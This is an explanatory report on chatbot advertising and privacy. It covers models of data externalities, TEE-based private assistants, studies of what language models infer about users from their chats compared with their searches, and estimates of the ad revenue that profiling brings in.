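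To put numbers into their model, suppose a provider wants to estimate one trait, such as the risk of a hereditary illness, in Alice and her brother Ben. Knowing the trait fully would be worth $10 per person to the provider. Alice and Ben would each want $12 to give up that much privacy, so overall it would be better if neither sold their data.

The model measures the provider's knowledge by how much the expected squared error of its best guess falls, given here as a percentage of the initial error. Alice's chats are imperfect evidence, and alone they reveal 50% of what there is to know about her. Suppose the correlation between the siblings' traits, ρ, is 0.9, on a scale from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical traits.

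1. If only Alice sells, she wants half of $12, or $6.00.
2. Her chats also reveal ρ² ÷ 2, or 40.5%, of what there is to know about Ben. He loses privacy worth $4.86 to him and gets nothing.
3. Ben's own chats would now add only another 22.2 percentage points, so he would sell them for 22.2% of $12, or $2.66.
4. The same is true of Alice once Ben sells. The provider can buy both sets of chats for $5.33 in total, which is less than Alice would have charged if she were the only seller.

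When both sell, the formulas are:

share known about each = 2 ÷ (4 − ρ²)

price for each = $12 × (2 − ρ²)² ÷ (2 × (4 − ρ²))

The provider now knows 62.7% about each sibling. This knowledge is worth $12.54 to the provider, which makes a profit of $7.21 after paying them. Alice and Ben each lose privacy worth $7.52 and receive $2.66, a net loss of $4.86. Together they lose $2.51 more than the provider gains.

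| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share known about each if both sell | 50% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| Value to the provider, per person | $5.00 | $5.33 | $6.27 |
| Price each would accept | $6.00 | $4.90 | $2.66 |
| Do they sell? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Net loss for each | None | $1.50 | $4.86 |

If the siblings' traits are uncorrelated, the market works. Each asks for more than the data is worth to the provider, so neither sells. Once the correlation ρ passes about 0.42, both sell data they would rather have kept private. Ben can't protect himself by refusing, because he loses $4.86 through Alice's chats whether he sells or not.

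Alice and Ben could avoid this outcome if both refused and trusted each other to keep refusing. The model assumes that the provider gets the outcome it prefers, which may seem unfair to them. But the provider could break such a pact by paying Alice the full $6.00, after which Ben would still accept $2.66. It would then pay $8.66 in total for knowledge worth $12.54.

Providers rarely pay cash for chats. The model also counts a free service as payment, so it predicts that users will accept a less valuable service for their data than they would if other people's data revealed nothing about them. The correlations don't have to be as high as those between siblings. Acemoglu and colleagues also modelled two groups of ten people, one of which valued privacy more. Because many weak clues add up, a fairly small correlation between the groups was enough for the data market to do more harm than good.

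In their model, more competition does not fix the problem and can make it worse. They considered taxing data transactions, which helps under some conditions, and having a trusted intermediary alter people's data to remove what it reveals about others. The third view rests mainly on the fact that Ben never agreed to anything, so a rule requiring Alice's consent does not protect him. A rule against inferring hereditary illness from chats would protect them both.

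The model does not show how large this effect is for chatbots. Its size depends on how closely users' traits are related, and on how many people value their privacy more than providers value the data. If Alice and Ben had each wanted less than $10, selling would have been efficient, and a ban would have prevented a beneficial sale.

### Users can switch, and most do not object

Opponents of new limits can point to users' attitudes and choices. Most users in Forrester's poll were willing to tolerate ads, and participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were more curious than upset about what a model could infer. Anyone who objects can choose an ad-free assistant. Economists have long found that most people will pay little to protect their data.

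VoxEU's *Can we have too much data*, an article on an earlier version of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, argues that those low payments can understate how much people value their privacy. If others have already revealed most of what a company wants to know about a person, that person has little left to protect and will not pay much to protect it. In the example, Alice accepts $2.66, although her lost privacy is worth $7.52 to her.

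But people who really don't care would behave the same way, so the low payments cannot settle the dispute. A better test would be to ask people what they would pay for a rule that protected everyone's data at once, and what they would pay to protect only their own. If they would pay much more for the rule, that would support the case for legal limits, though some of the difference could reflect concern for other people.

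Being able to switch providers helps more with changing terms than with the other two problems. Users can leave a company that adds ads, especially if they can take their saved memories with them. But they can't pick the provider that infers less about them, because they never see the inferences, and Ben can't move Alice to a different chatbot.

### Assistants whose provider cannot read the chats

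A law can make a promise binding. So can building an assistant whose provider cannot read the conversations, and therefore cannot use them to build profiles or train models.

The simplest way to do this is to run the model on the user's own phone or computer. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) say they worry less about AI features when all the computing happens on the device. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* calls local processing the baseline for anyone who wants AI in private messages. But a phone cannot run the largest models, so an assistant that runs on one is less capable.

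A larger model needs a server, and ordinary encryption does not keep a chat secret there. It protects the text in transit and in storage, but the server has to decrypt the text to process it (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Confidential computing decrypts and processes the text inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the server's hardware that the server's own operating system and administrators are not supposed to be able to read.

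Meta announced the largest consumer version in May 2026. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* promised that no one, including Meta, could read conversations in Incognito Chat, a mode of Meta AI for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Christakis and Swire describe how it works:

1. The user's phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly. Fastly can see who the user is but not the message, while Meta receives the encrypted message without the user's identity.
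2. The phone asks the server's hardware for cryptographic proof of which program it is running. If this does not match the version that Meta has publicly logged, the phone refuses to send the message.
3. The phone encrypts the message with a temporary key that it shares only with the TEE.
4. The TEE decrypts the message, runs the model, encrypts the reply and erases the conversation from its memory.

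Christakis and Swire conclude that Meta cannot use these chats for training or advertising, as long as no information about the text leaves the TEE by another route. Meta's public documentation did not explicitly address advertising. Meta, one of the world's largest advertising companies, still uses ordinary Meta AI chats to choose ads, and users have to select the private option.

Apple announced a similar design, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. *Никакой магии, чистый хардварный параноический кайф* (Antipov, 2026) describes an assistant, introduced by the browser company Brave in October 2026, that should prevent even Brave from seeing requests, though without an absolute guarantee. The Canadian company Cohere offers confidential computing to businesses, and plans to publish the software so that auditors can check that it keeps no logs.

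Confer, from a co-founder of the messaging app Signal, runs openly available models inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Dataconomy's *Signal co-founder launches privacy-focused AI service Confer* (2026) gives the price as $35 a month, more than four times that of ChatGPT Go. The free version allows 20 messages a day and five active chats. Lumo, from the Swiss company Proton, instead protects conversations in storage. Proton's *Lumo* says that only the user's device can decrypt saved conversations and that the company keeps no logs. Lumo's code is open to inspection, but published code alone cannot prove what is running on a server.

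#### How far the protection goes

These assistants resemble messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message. With an assistant, however, the recipient's device is a machine in the provider's data center. The user has to trust the chip maker, the code in the TEE and the independence of the relay.

Auditors have found weaknesses in the system behind Incognito Chat. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems found in a pre-launch audit. Eight were serious, including one that could have let a malicious program outside the TEE read protected memory. Meta fixed all eight before launch. A second firm, NCC Group, reviewed the source code of WhatsApp's message summaries, which use the same system, and confirmed that it did not keep messages. NCC Group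 also warned that users' anonymity depends on Meta and the relay not colluding. The audits support Meta's account of the design, but other researchers have broken TEEs, and Meta physically controls the machines.

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted text without decrypting it, so secrecy would depend on mathematics rather than on trusted hardware. According to *AI Assistants*, a blog post on encrypted messaging, it requires far too much computation for large models. The company Belfort has a public research preview that runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on encrypted text, but tells visitors not to enter real sensitive data.

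#### What users and providers give up

Incognito Chat handles only text and forgets each conversation when the user leaves it. A provider could in principle keep memories inside the protected system, and Confer's paid plan includes personalization, but Meta chose to offer none. The safety trade-off is harder because employees cannot read dangerous conversations to review them. Automatic checks can still run inside the TEE, and users can report messages. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* argues that Meta was right to accept both this limit on safety review and the loss of personalized advertising.

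The provider still has to pay for the computing, and gets neither profiles nor training data in return. It can charge a subscription fee, as Confer does, or cover the cost from another business, as Meta can. A company that depends on advertising has little reason to make such a mode the default.

Providers could still show contextual ads, since software inside the TEE or on the phone could choose an ad without showing them the conversation. They could also still have an incentive to favor advertisers in the answers. A company could train a model to favor certain products and then run it on secure hardware. The user's phone would confirm that the server was running the published program, but this would not show whether the model's advice was biased.

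## What chats reveal compared with search history

Much of the objection to ads in chatbots depends on the claim that people reveal more in conversations than in a search box. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of tracking on chatbot websites, contrasts a search query of a few keywords with a prompt that may describe symptoms, legal trouble or money worries. OpenAI uses the same contrast to sell ads.

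A prompt is usually longer than a search query, but short queries add up over months. To test whether chats reveal more than searches, researchers need both from the same people, along with accurate information about those people to check inferences against.

### Search logs and forum posts

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published three months of its users' searches for researchers to study. The release covered 21 million queries from 657,426 accounts, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006). AOL had replaced usernames with numbers, but within days the New York Times had identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow. According to the newspaper's account, quoted in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006), she had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people called Arnold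 and for homes sold in a particular subdivision.

Arnold often looked up her friends' illnesses, so anyone who assumed those searches were about her own health would have wrongly concluded that she had many diseases.

Finding Arnold took little investigation, but the reporters had to do it themselves. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed in *Beyond Memorization* that a language model could do similar work cheaply. They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked it to guess traits such as location, income and sex. In one example, a user complained about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 placed the user in Melbourne, which is known for that maneuver.

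GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. But the researchers had worked out the correct answers themselves by reading the profiles, and kept only those they were fairly certain of. The figure therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers about traits that a reader could work out, rather than how often it would be right about an ordinary person.

### What people write in chats

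Zaman and Garimella (2026) had better evidence in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and answer a survey about themselves, which let the researchers check each guess about a user against that user's own answer. Their main sample has 1,057 users.

They first used Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, to look for personal information in all 1.24 million donated messages, and found some in 34.5%. Of the messages with personal information, a quarter were about the user's job or education, 19% about lifestyle and habits, and 12% about mood or personality. About 5% were about physical or mental health, which is more than 22,000 messages, or just under 2% of all those donated. Users rarely stated their age or gender outright.

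"Personal information" is a broad category here. One user wrote of feeling short of oxygen every day after drinking milk tea in the early morning. Another mentioned blocking ads in Firefox, which the model classed as a lifestyle disclosure. The model was also instructed to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise. That assumption, which could also have misled a reader of Arnold's searches, may have raised the count.

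The median user first revealed something personal 14% of the way through their history, and users kept doing so at a fairly steady rate. On average, the first half of a history contained 52% of its personal messages. A provider that keeps logs for twice as long can therefore expect to collect roughly twice as many disclosures.

Zaman and Garimella compared chats and search queries by testing what a model could infer from each. They did not count disclosures in the search queries, so the 34.5% figure is not evidence that chats contain more disclosures.

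### What a model infers from the remaining messages

For this test, the researchers removed every message in which the model had detected users identifying themselves, for example as a single mother or a 22-year-old student. Llama then predicted each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

They scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of people placed in a group who belong there (precision) with the share of the group's members that the model finds (recall):

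F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Llama labelled 237 people as women and was right about 181 of them, a precision of 0.76. The sample contained 360 women, so recall was 0.50 and F1 for women was 0.61. The weighted F1 in the table, which has a maximum of 1, averages the groups' F1 scores in proportion to their size.

| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
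|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Country has the highest score but is the least worrying result, because messages in Portuguese point to Brazil and a provider can usually tell a user's country from the internet connection anyway. For age, Llama did barely better than the conventional classifier, which used features such as word choice, punctuation and topics.

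Reading more of a user's messages improved Llama's guesses about some traits much more than others. Llama guessed gender correctly for 73% of users after reading the first 5% of their messages and for 76% after reading all of them, so a provider interested only in gender would gain little by keeping more than that first 5%. Over the same range, accuracy rose from 59% to 81% for country and from 43% to 52% for age. For Brazilians, however, accuracy on country fell from 94% after a quarter of their messages to 81% after all of them.

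A provider could probably profile users more accurately than the researchers did. It has the messages they removed and the user's account details, and it can use a stronger model. When Zaman and Garimella compared models on samples of 100 guesses, accuracy for age rose from 38% with an 8-billion-parameter model to 51% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. They point out that a commercial model might refuse to profile people, but a provider decides what its own model refuses.

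The sample limits how widely these numbers apply. The donors came from Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They were younger, more comfortable with technology and more fluent in English than their countries' populations, and two thirds were men. None lived in the United States or Europe.

### The same people's searches

Of the Indian participants, 212 also donated their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube watch history. Zaman and Garimella asked Llama to guess six traits from each source separately. The table gives the weighted F1, with the best source for each trait in bold.

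| Trait | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube videos watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | **0.54** | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Education | **0.78** | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Voting preference | **0.52** | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | **0.62** | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | **0.83** | 0.72 |
| Gender | 0.88 | **0.90** | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Chats were best for inferring age, education and voting preference, while searches were best for gender, religion and income. The gender scores are less impressive than they look, because 174 of the 212 people were men and guessing "male" every time would have scored 0.74. The advantage of Google searches over chats for gender came from about three more women being correctly identified.

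With so few people, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so only the larger gaps deserve attention, such as the 0.12 gap for religion between YouTube searches and chats, or the 0.10 gap for age between chats and Google searches.

A short query can reveal more than a long conversation. For example, people search YouTube for particular prayers, rituals and translations of scripture, and one such search may be enough to identify their religion. Income was harder to guess. Searches for premium services or business software pointed to high earners, but well-paid people also look up ordinary things, and students and people on low incomes research expensive products and qualifications they may never buy. A query can show what someone is curious about without showing what they can afford, and the same is presumably true of a question to a chatbot.

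For these six traits, chats were about as revealing as searches and not clearly more so, which counts against the simplest version of the claim. But the test measured only broad categories. Someone who has searched for a divorce lawyer and someone who has spent a month describing a failing marriage to ChatGPT might both fall in the 35–44 age bracket, and the F1 score would not reflect how much more the provider knows about the second person.

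The comparison also looks at each source separately, but Google can hold a person's searches, YouTube history and Gemini chats at once. Since different sources were best for different traits, a company that combined them could probably build a fuller profile than it could from any one source.

People can reveal a lot about themselves without typing anything. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the ads that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians. From the ads alone, the model inferred education, employment status and party preference more accurately than estimates based on census data, and at least as well as human judges. Facebook had chosen the ads partly to suit each user, so they reflected what its systems had already learned about that person. A browser extension that can read the page could collect the same information.

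### Personality is harder to infer

Conversations should have a clearer advantage in revealing personality, because people discuss their feelings in them, but the evidence so far is modest. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (2026), Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey trained small language models on 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people, then tested whether the models could sort users into three classes for each trait. The models did better than chance in several cases. The clearest was extraversion, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms when the models used conversations about relationships and personal reflection.

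*AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a best accuracy of 60%, which still means misjudging two people in five. Random guessing among three equally sized classes would be right a third of the time.

Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 Mini and models from Meta and DeepSeek on 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional experiences. It compared the models' judgments with a short personality questionnaire each person had filled in, and concluded that the models had limited ability to infer personality. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

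### Who the model gets wrong

In the four-country test, Llama mistook women for men far more often than the reverse. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men (46%) and gave no clear answer for another 14, so it correctly identified only half of them. It classified 56 of the 697 men as women (8%).

Llama did not place any of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the correct age group. Among the 212 Indians, it misclassified all 18 people in that group whichever source it used, so the failure is not limited to chats. OpenAI relies on age estimates to keep ads away from children. Zaman and Garimella studied only adults and a different model, but age was the trait Llama was worst at inferring in the main test.

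Llama also placed about a quarter of the Nigerians and nearly half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country. It chose a country outside the four in the study 124 times, and 113 of those answers were the United States or Britain.

Zaman and Garimella had told the model to explain each guess, and they read 600 of the explanations. They found four recurring stereotypes:

- Questions about programming, Linux or finance pointed to a man.
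- Advanced technical skill pointed to someone in a Western country.
- Fluent English without local slang or currency pointed to an American.
- An interest in modern software pointed to someone young, even when a user over 45 was asking about 3D modelling.

A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so these causes are unproven, though the errors are consistent with them. The stereotypes also worked fairly well on average because the sample was mostly young men. A provider that checks only overall accuracy could miss that the system fails almost completely for one group.

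### What a wrong guess costs

A provider can profit from inferences that are often wrong, as long as they target ads better than showing them to everyone. Suppose a company wants to reach women among these 1,057 users. If it shows its ad to everyone, 34% of the people who see it are women. If it shows the ad only to the 237 people whom Llama labelled as women, the share rises to 76%. The company misses half of the women, but each view is more than twice as likely to reach one. If it pays per click, it pays nothing for the men who ignore the ad.

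The same system would be useless to a company selling pension advice to people over 45. The company would eventually notice the poor results and stop paying. An older user wouldn't see the ad, and so would have no similar sign that the system was failing.

How much a person loses by not seeing an ad depends on what it offers, and missing a discount on shoes hardly matters. Zaman and Garimella warn that companies could use inferred traits to decide who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing, though they did not measure whether any company does this. A female programmer whom the system misclassifies as a man might never see a recruitment campaign aimed at women in her field. She could not object, because she would not know about the campaign or the misclassification.

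A wrong inference can also accidentally protect someone, because the provider has failed to learn a fact she may have wanted to keep private. In this sample, though, the people protected this way were mostly those who did not fit the model's stereotypes, and they were exposed instead to decisions based on a false description. Better models would make fewer errors, but they would also correctly infer facts that more people may want to keep private.

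### How users judge inferences about themselves

In the survey behind *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), more than 80% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered chats more sensitive than emails or social media posts, but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. Their ratings of chats and browsing history did not differ significantly.

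Those respondents judged types of data in general, while Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 participants about specific inferences from their own ChatGPT histories. Each person picked six that stood out, and the software added others it had scored as most sensitive, for a total of 215.

The participants judged 77% of the inferences to be accurate. This figure is not directly comparable with Zaman and Garimella's scores, because people readily agree with vague descriptions of themselves, whereas an age bracket is either right or wrong. Comfort with the inferences averaged 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, but 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one.

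Some of the discomfort came from mistakes. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the software mistook a detail in it for a fact about the applicant. It treated another participant's single request as a lasting habit. Participants found 22 inferences inaccurate and uncomfortable. Another 15 were accurate but still unwelcome, including one about legal records that touched on a participant's gender identity.

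People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (an average comfort score of 1.74) than with intrusive inferences they had expected (3.17). One participant was startled that the software had inferred she might be socially isolated. She did not dispute it, but had not realized that her earlier chats could suggest it. A provider can avoid such reactions by never showing users what it infers, but then users cannot correct the inferences.

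Comfort fell sharply when Monteiro and colleagues asked about advertisers.

| Use of the inference | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's provider improves future conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers show relevant ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Outside tools act on the user's behalf | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Even inferences about interests, the least contentious kind, scored below the midpoint of 3 for advertising. Participants said they had chosen to deal with the chatbot's provider and got something in return, but had no such arrangement with advertisers. Some worried that advertisers would exploit a health condition or another weakness. Forrester's finding that most people would keep using an assistant with ads is consistent with this, since people often keep using services that make them uneasy.

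The study is too small to show how common these attitudes are. All 18 participants lived in the United States, 15 used language models every day, and their average self-rated familiarity with AI was 4.3 out of 5. They also saw the inferences in a research tool, where nobody could use that information to sell anything.

The questionnaire asked about providers using information to improve conversations and advertisers using it for ads, but not about a provider choosing the ads itself, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT. Participants might have accepted this because the information stays with a company they chose, or objected because it is still used to sell them something. Their answers don't show whether who holds the information matters more to them than what it is used for.

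## What the inferences are worth and who gains

A provider can make money from a profile full of errors, but only if using the profile earns more than using the current message alone. A shoe company will pay to reach someone who asks ChatGPT for running shoes, whether or not the ad system has her age. Her age is worth the extra amount the company would pay if the system had it.

The best measurements of this extra value come from ordinary websites, where ad companies use third-party cookies to recognize the same browser on many sites and build a profile of its user. Without the cookie, advertisers can still bid based on the page, the device and the rough location. The difference between ad prices with and without the cookie shows what the profile is worth.

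### Ads with and without a profile

In 2010 the American ad industry launched AdChoices, a program that let people opt out of ads based on their browsing. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, used records from an ad exchange, a marketplace that auctions ad space, to see how opting out affected prices. Only 0.23% of American ad views came from people who had opted out. Their ads sold for 52% less than comparable ads shown to people who allowed targeting. The researchers estimated the loss at about $8.58 in ad spending for each American who opted out. They adjusted for the fact that these people might visit different websites from everyone else, as AdExchanger's *Marketing Professor Garrett Johnson Wants You To Know* explains.

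*Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019) found a much smaller effect. The study used data on millions of ads shown on a media company's 60 newspaper and magazine sites during one week in May 2016. Ads shown to visitors with a cookie averaged $1.18 per thousand views, and the rest averaged $0.74.

Cookies explain only part of that gap, because visitors without them also tend to use different devices and browsers. To correct for this, the researchers estimated each visitor's chance of having a cookie and gave more weight to visitors who didn't match the estimate. For example, a visitor with a 90% chance of having a cookie who had none counted ten times, because she stands in for many similar people who did have one. After this and other corrections, the averages were $1.02 with a cookie and $0.93 without, a difference of 9%. A second calculation used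 logarithms, which give less weight to the few most expensive ads, and produced the study's headline figure of 4%.

### Why the estimates differ

Laub, Miller and Skiera (2023), in *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*, point out that the 52% describes what advertisers paid, not what publishers received. Intermediaries take a cut, so the two figures could differ. But Johnson, in *Economics of Digital Ad Identity*, reports that payments to publishers and to intermediaries fell by roughly the same proportion, so the cut probably explains little of the gap.

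The kind of publisher may matter more. Reading a fashion or car magazine reveals an interest, so an advertiser who can see the page has less need of a profile. A general news story reveals much less about its readers. In 2019 Google ran a randomized experiment on its 500 largest publishers, whose revenue fell by 52% without third-party cookies. News publishers lost more, 62% on average, according to Google. Only about a fifth of the sites that Marotta and colleagues studied were news sites.

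Their adjustment for the kind of advertiser that bought each ad may also have removed part of the effect they wanted to measure. If a cookie attracts a different kind of advertiser that pays more, such as a shop whose website the visitor has just left, the adjustment can hide that gain.

The most convincing estimate comes from a later experiment, designed by Google and the UK's competition authority, that assigned Chrome users to groups with and without cookies. Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi analyzed more than 200 million of the experiment's ad views, across more than 5,000 publishers, in *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* MediaCat's *Study* reports that removing cookies reduced publishers' revenue by 29.1%. Google had hoped to replace cookies with Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools for targeting ads without revealing a person's detailed browsing history. These tools recovered only about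 4% of the lost revenue, according to Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*, partly because few companies had adopted them and they made ads load more slowly. The competition authority similarly found that revenue per ad view was about 30% lower without cookies, even with the new tools, according to PPC Land.

Even 29% may overstate what publishers would lose if nobody had cookies, because advertisers in the experiment could move their money to people who still had them. Without that option, some advertisers would pay more for ads based on the page's content, though Johnson expects others to spend less.

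### Why a search query is often enough

The results for search ads look very different. In Google's own tests, described earlier, removing each kind of personal data reduced search ad revenue by no more than 5%. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that search keywords already express what a person wants, so advertisers can bid on that directly. *Context information increases revenue in ad auctions* (2020) presents evidence that context matters for display ads too, because buyers value information about the page on top of what they already know about the user.

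A chat resembles a search in this respect, but what the user wants can change as it goes on. Xu and colleagues describe a conversation about a family trip to New York that moves from attractions to hotels, transport and budgets. They propose that advertisers bid on broad topics, such as hotels or airlines, while the platform estimates how likely each topic is to fit a given point in the answer:

value of a position to an advertiser = sum over topics of (bid for the topic × probability that the topic fits)

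If an airline bids $4 for the flights topic and nothing for the others, a position with a 70% chance of being about flights is worth $2.80 to it. The advertiser never sees the conversation, and the calculation uses nothing from the user's past.

This method works less well when one topic covers people with very different needs. A traveler who has just received a bonus might want a first-class flight, while one who is short of money might take a long-distance bus. A budget airline gains from finding passengers who want economy seats but little from finding business travelers. Inferring a user's income from earlier chats would help the system tell these travelers apart, unless she has already mentioned her budget in the current chat.

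The value of inferences to a chatbot's ad business therefore probably lies between the 5% for search and the 29% for display ads, and closer to the search figure when people ask about products. OpenAI could measure this value by randomly switching off personalization for some users. Comparing people who chose to switch it off with everyone else would be less reliable because people who opt out, like AdChoices users, may not be typical.

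### A dollar a year per user

ChatGPT's ads reached an annual run rate of $1 billion in August 2026, when OpenAI had more than 1 billion weekly users. That is about $1 per user per year. If inferences account for 5 to 29% of that revenue, they earn OpenAI 5 to 29 cents per user per year.

| Source of revenue | Basis of the estimate | Revenue per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT ads | $1 billion run rate, 1 billion weekly users | $1 |
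| Meta's ads | About $160 billion in 2024, 3.35 billion daily users | $48 |
| Google's ads | $260 billion in 2024, assuming 5 billion users | $52 |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 a month | $96 per subscriber |

The Meta figures come from its annual results, and the Google revenue figure comes from Xu and colleagues. The companies count users differently, so the comparison is rough. It also understates what ChatGPT earns from people who can see ads, because in August the ads ran in only about 40 countries and not on the more expensive plans.

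For ads that advertisers pay for by the click, three things determine the revenue per user:

ad revenue per user = ads seen × share of ads clicked × price per click

OpenAI's recommended range for bids starts at $3 a click. At that price, revenue of $1 per user a year equals one click for every three users, and matching Meta's $48 would take 16 clicks a year from each user.

OpenAI could show many more ads. WrittenlyHub's *OpenAI Called Ads a Last Resort* reports that during the pilot in March, about 85% of eligible users could see ads, but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day. Revenue per user would rise 48-fold if OpenAI reached three times as many people with ads, showed each of them four times as many, and earned four times as much per ad. Reaching more people and showing them more ads requires no personal data. Profiles could help raise revenue per ad, but if revenue is 29% lower without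 them, they would multiply it by only 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.71).

The incentive to profile users would still grow with the business. At $48 per user, 29% is almost $14 a year.

### Forecasts and advertisers' doubts

In April OpenAI expected to earn $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* reports that annualized ad revenue has grown to $1 billion from $100 million in March, and says this brings the target closer. But by the end of August the ads had been running for less than seven months and had earned much less at first, so OpenAI had probably made well under $500 million from them. To reach $2.5 billion, it would have to earn more than $2 billion in the last four months of the year, which is an average run rate of more than $6 billion.

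Ads also still bring in a small share of OpenAI's revenue. The research firm Sacra puts the company's total annualized revenue at $40 billion in July, so ads made up about 2.5% of it. Xu and colleagues report that ChatGPT had over 50 million paying subscribers earlier in the year. If each paid only $8 a month, the price of Go, they would bring in $4.8 billion a year, nearly five times as much as the ads. OpenAI's computing alone cost an estimated $9 billion or more in 2025, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*.

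Anthropic has no ad revenue and depends mainly on business clients. Sacra estimates that OpenAI also gets more than half of its revenue from businesses, so neither company currently depends on ads to fund most of its work.

The advertising company WPP Media projects that ads in generative AI will bring in $100 billion worldwide by 2030, and that much of it will go to OpenAI and Google (Axios, 2026).

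MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that a few days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion milestone, agencies complained on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results from ChatGPT ads. In its announcement, OpenAI cited an online shop that made $3 in sales for every $1 it spent on ads over 28 days. If a shop keeps 30 cents of each dollar in sales after paying for its goods, it would have 90 cents left to cover each $1 of advertising, so it would lose money unless the new customers came back. OpenAI also reported that more than 80% of one technology partner's visitors from ChatGPT ads were new customers.

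In most campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or let OpenAI optimize for outcomes such as purchases, so OpenAI's income depends more on predicting what users will do. If a profile raises the chance of a click from 1% to 1.3%, a provider paid per click earns 30% more from the same ad. A provider paid per thousand views would benefit only later, if advertisers noticed and raised their bids.

### Who keeps the gains

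*Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026) found limited evidence in published research for the ad industry's claim that targeting benefits everyone involved. The firms between advertisers and publishers have clearly done well. In an antitrust complaint cited in the article, the US Justice Department said that Google kept, on average, more than 30% of the advertising money that passed through its ad technology.

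The evidence on merchants is mixed. After Europe restricted the use of personal data in advertising, online ads became 65% less effective at changing people's stated intent to buy. But the Dutch public broadcaster's sales company, Ster, found no significant difference in clicks or purchases after it removed cookies. An ad can also win a customer from a rival, which helps one shop but not merchants as a whole. Consumers may spend less time searching, but Moradi and colleagues also cite some evidence of higher prices, worse products and online fraud.

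Acquisti and Johnson disagree about regulation as well as measurement, and each has produced part of the evidence for his own side. Acquisti worked on the study that found the 4% effect, and Johnson worked on those that found 52% and 29%.

On most websites, the publisher and the ad companies divide the ad revenue. OpenAI owns the space where ChatGPT's ads appear and also runs the auction, so it can keep most of both shares. It therefore has more reason than a typical news site to improve its profiles of users.

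### A model of quality, ads and prices

Ad revenue can also affect users indirectly, by paying for better free service or by changing what a subscription costs. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a company that chooses the quality, advertising and price of each of its plans together. Their model uses these variables:

- **θ** is how much a user values quality, from 0 to 1. Users are spread evenly over this range, and the company cannot see where any one of them falls.
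- **q** is the quality supplied, through a better model, longer reasoning or more generous usage limits.
- **α** is the amount of advertising, from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum.
- **T** is the subscription price.
- **δ** is the share of quality that maximum advertising destroys, for example because users trust the answers less or hold back details.
- **λ** is the extra ad revenue from each unit of quality at maximum advertising.
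- **r** sets the ad revenue that does not depend on quality.

The user's benefit and the company's profit from that user are:

net benefit = θ × q × (1 − δα) − T

profit = T + λqα + r(α − α²/2) − q²/2

The last term is the cost of computing, which quadruples when quality doubles.

A company selling only subscriptions may refuse to serve people who would pay more than their service costs. Imagine 100 users spaced evenly from 0 to 1. If the company adds one unit of quality to the plan for the user at 0.4, it can charge her 0.4 more. But the 60 users above her could now switch down to the improved plan. To keep them on their own plans, the company has to cut each of their prices by 0.01, or 0.6 in total, so it loses 0.2 even before paying for the computing. Economists call this adjusted figure the user's virtual value:

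virtual value = θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1

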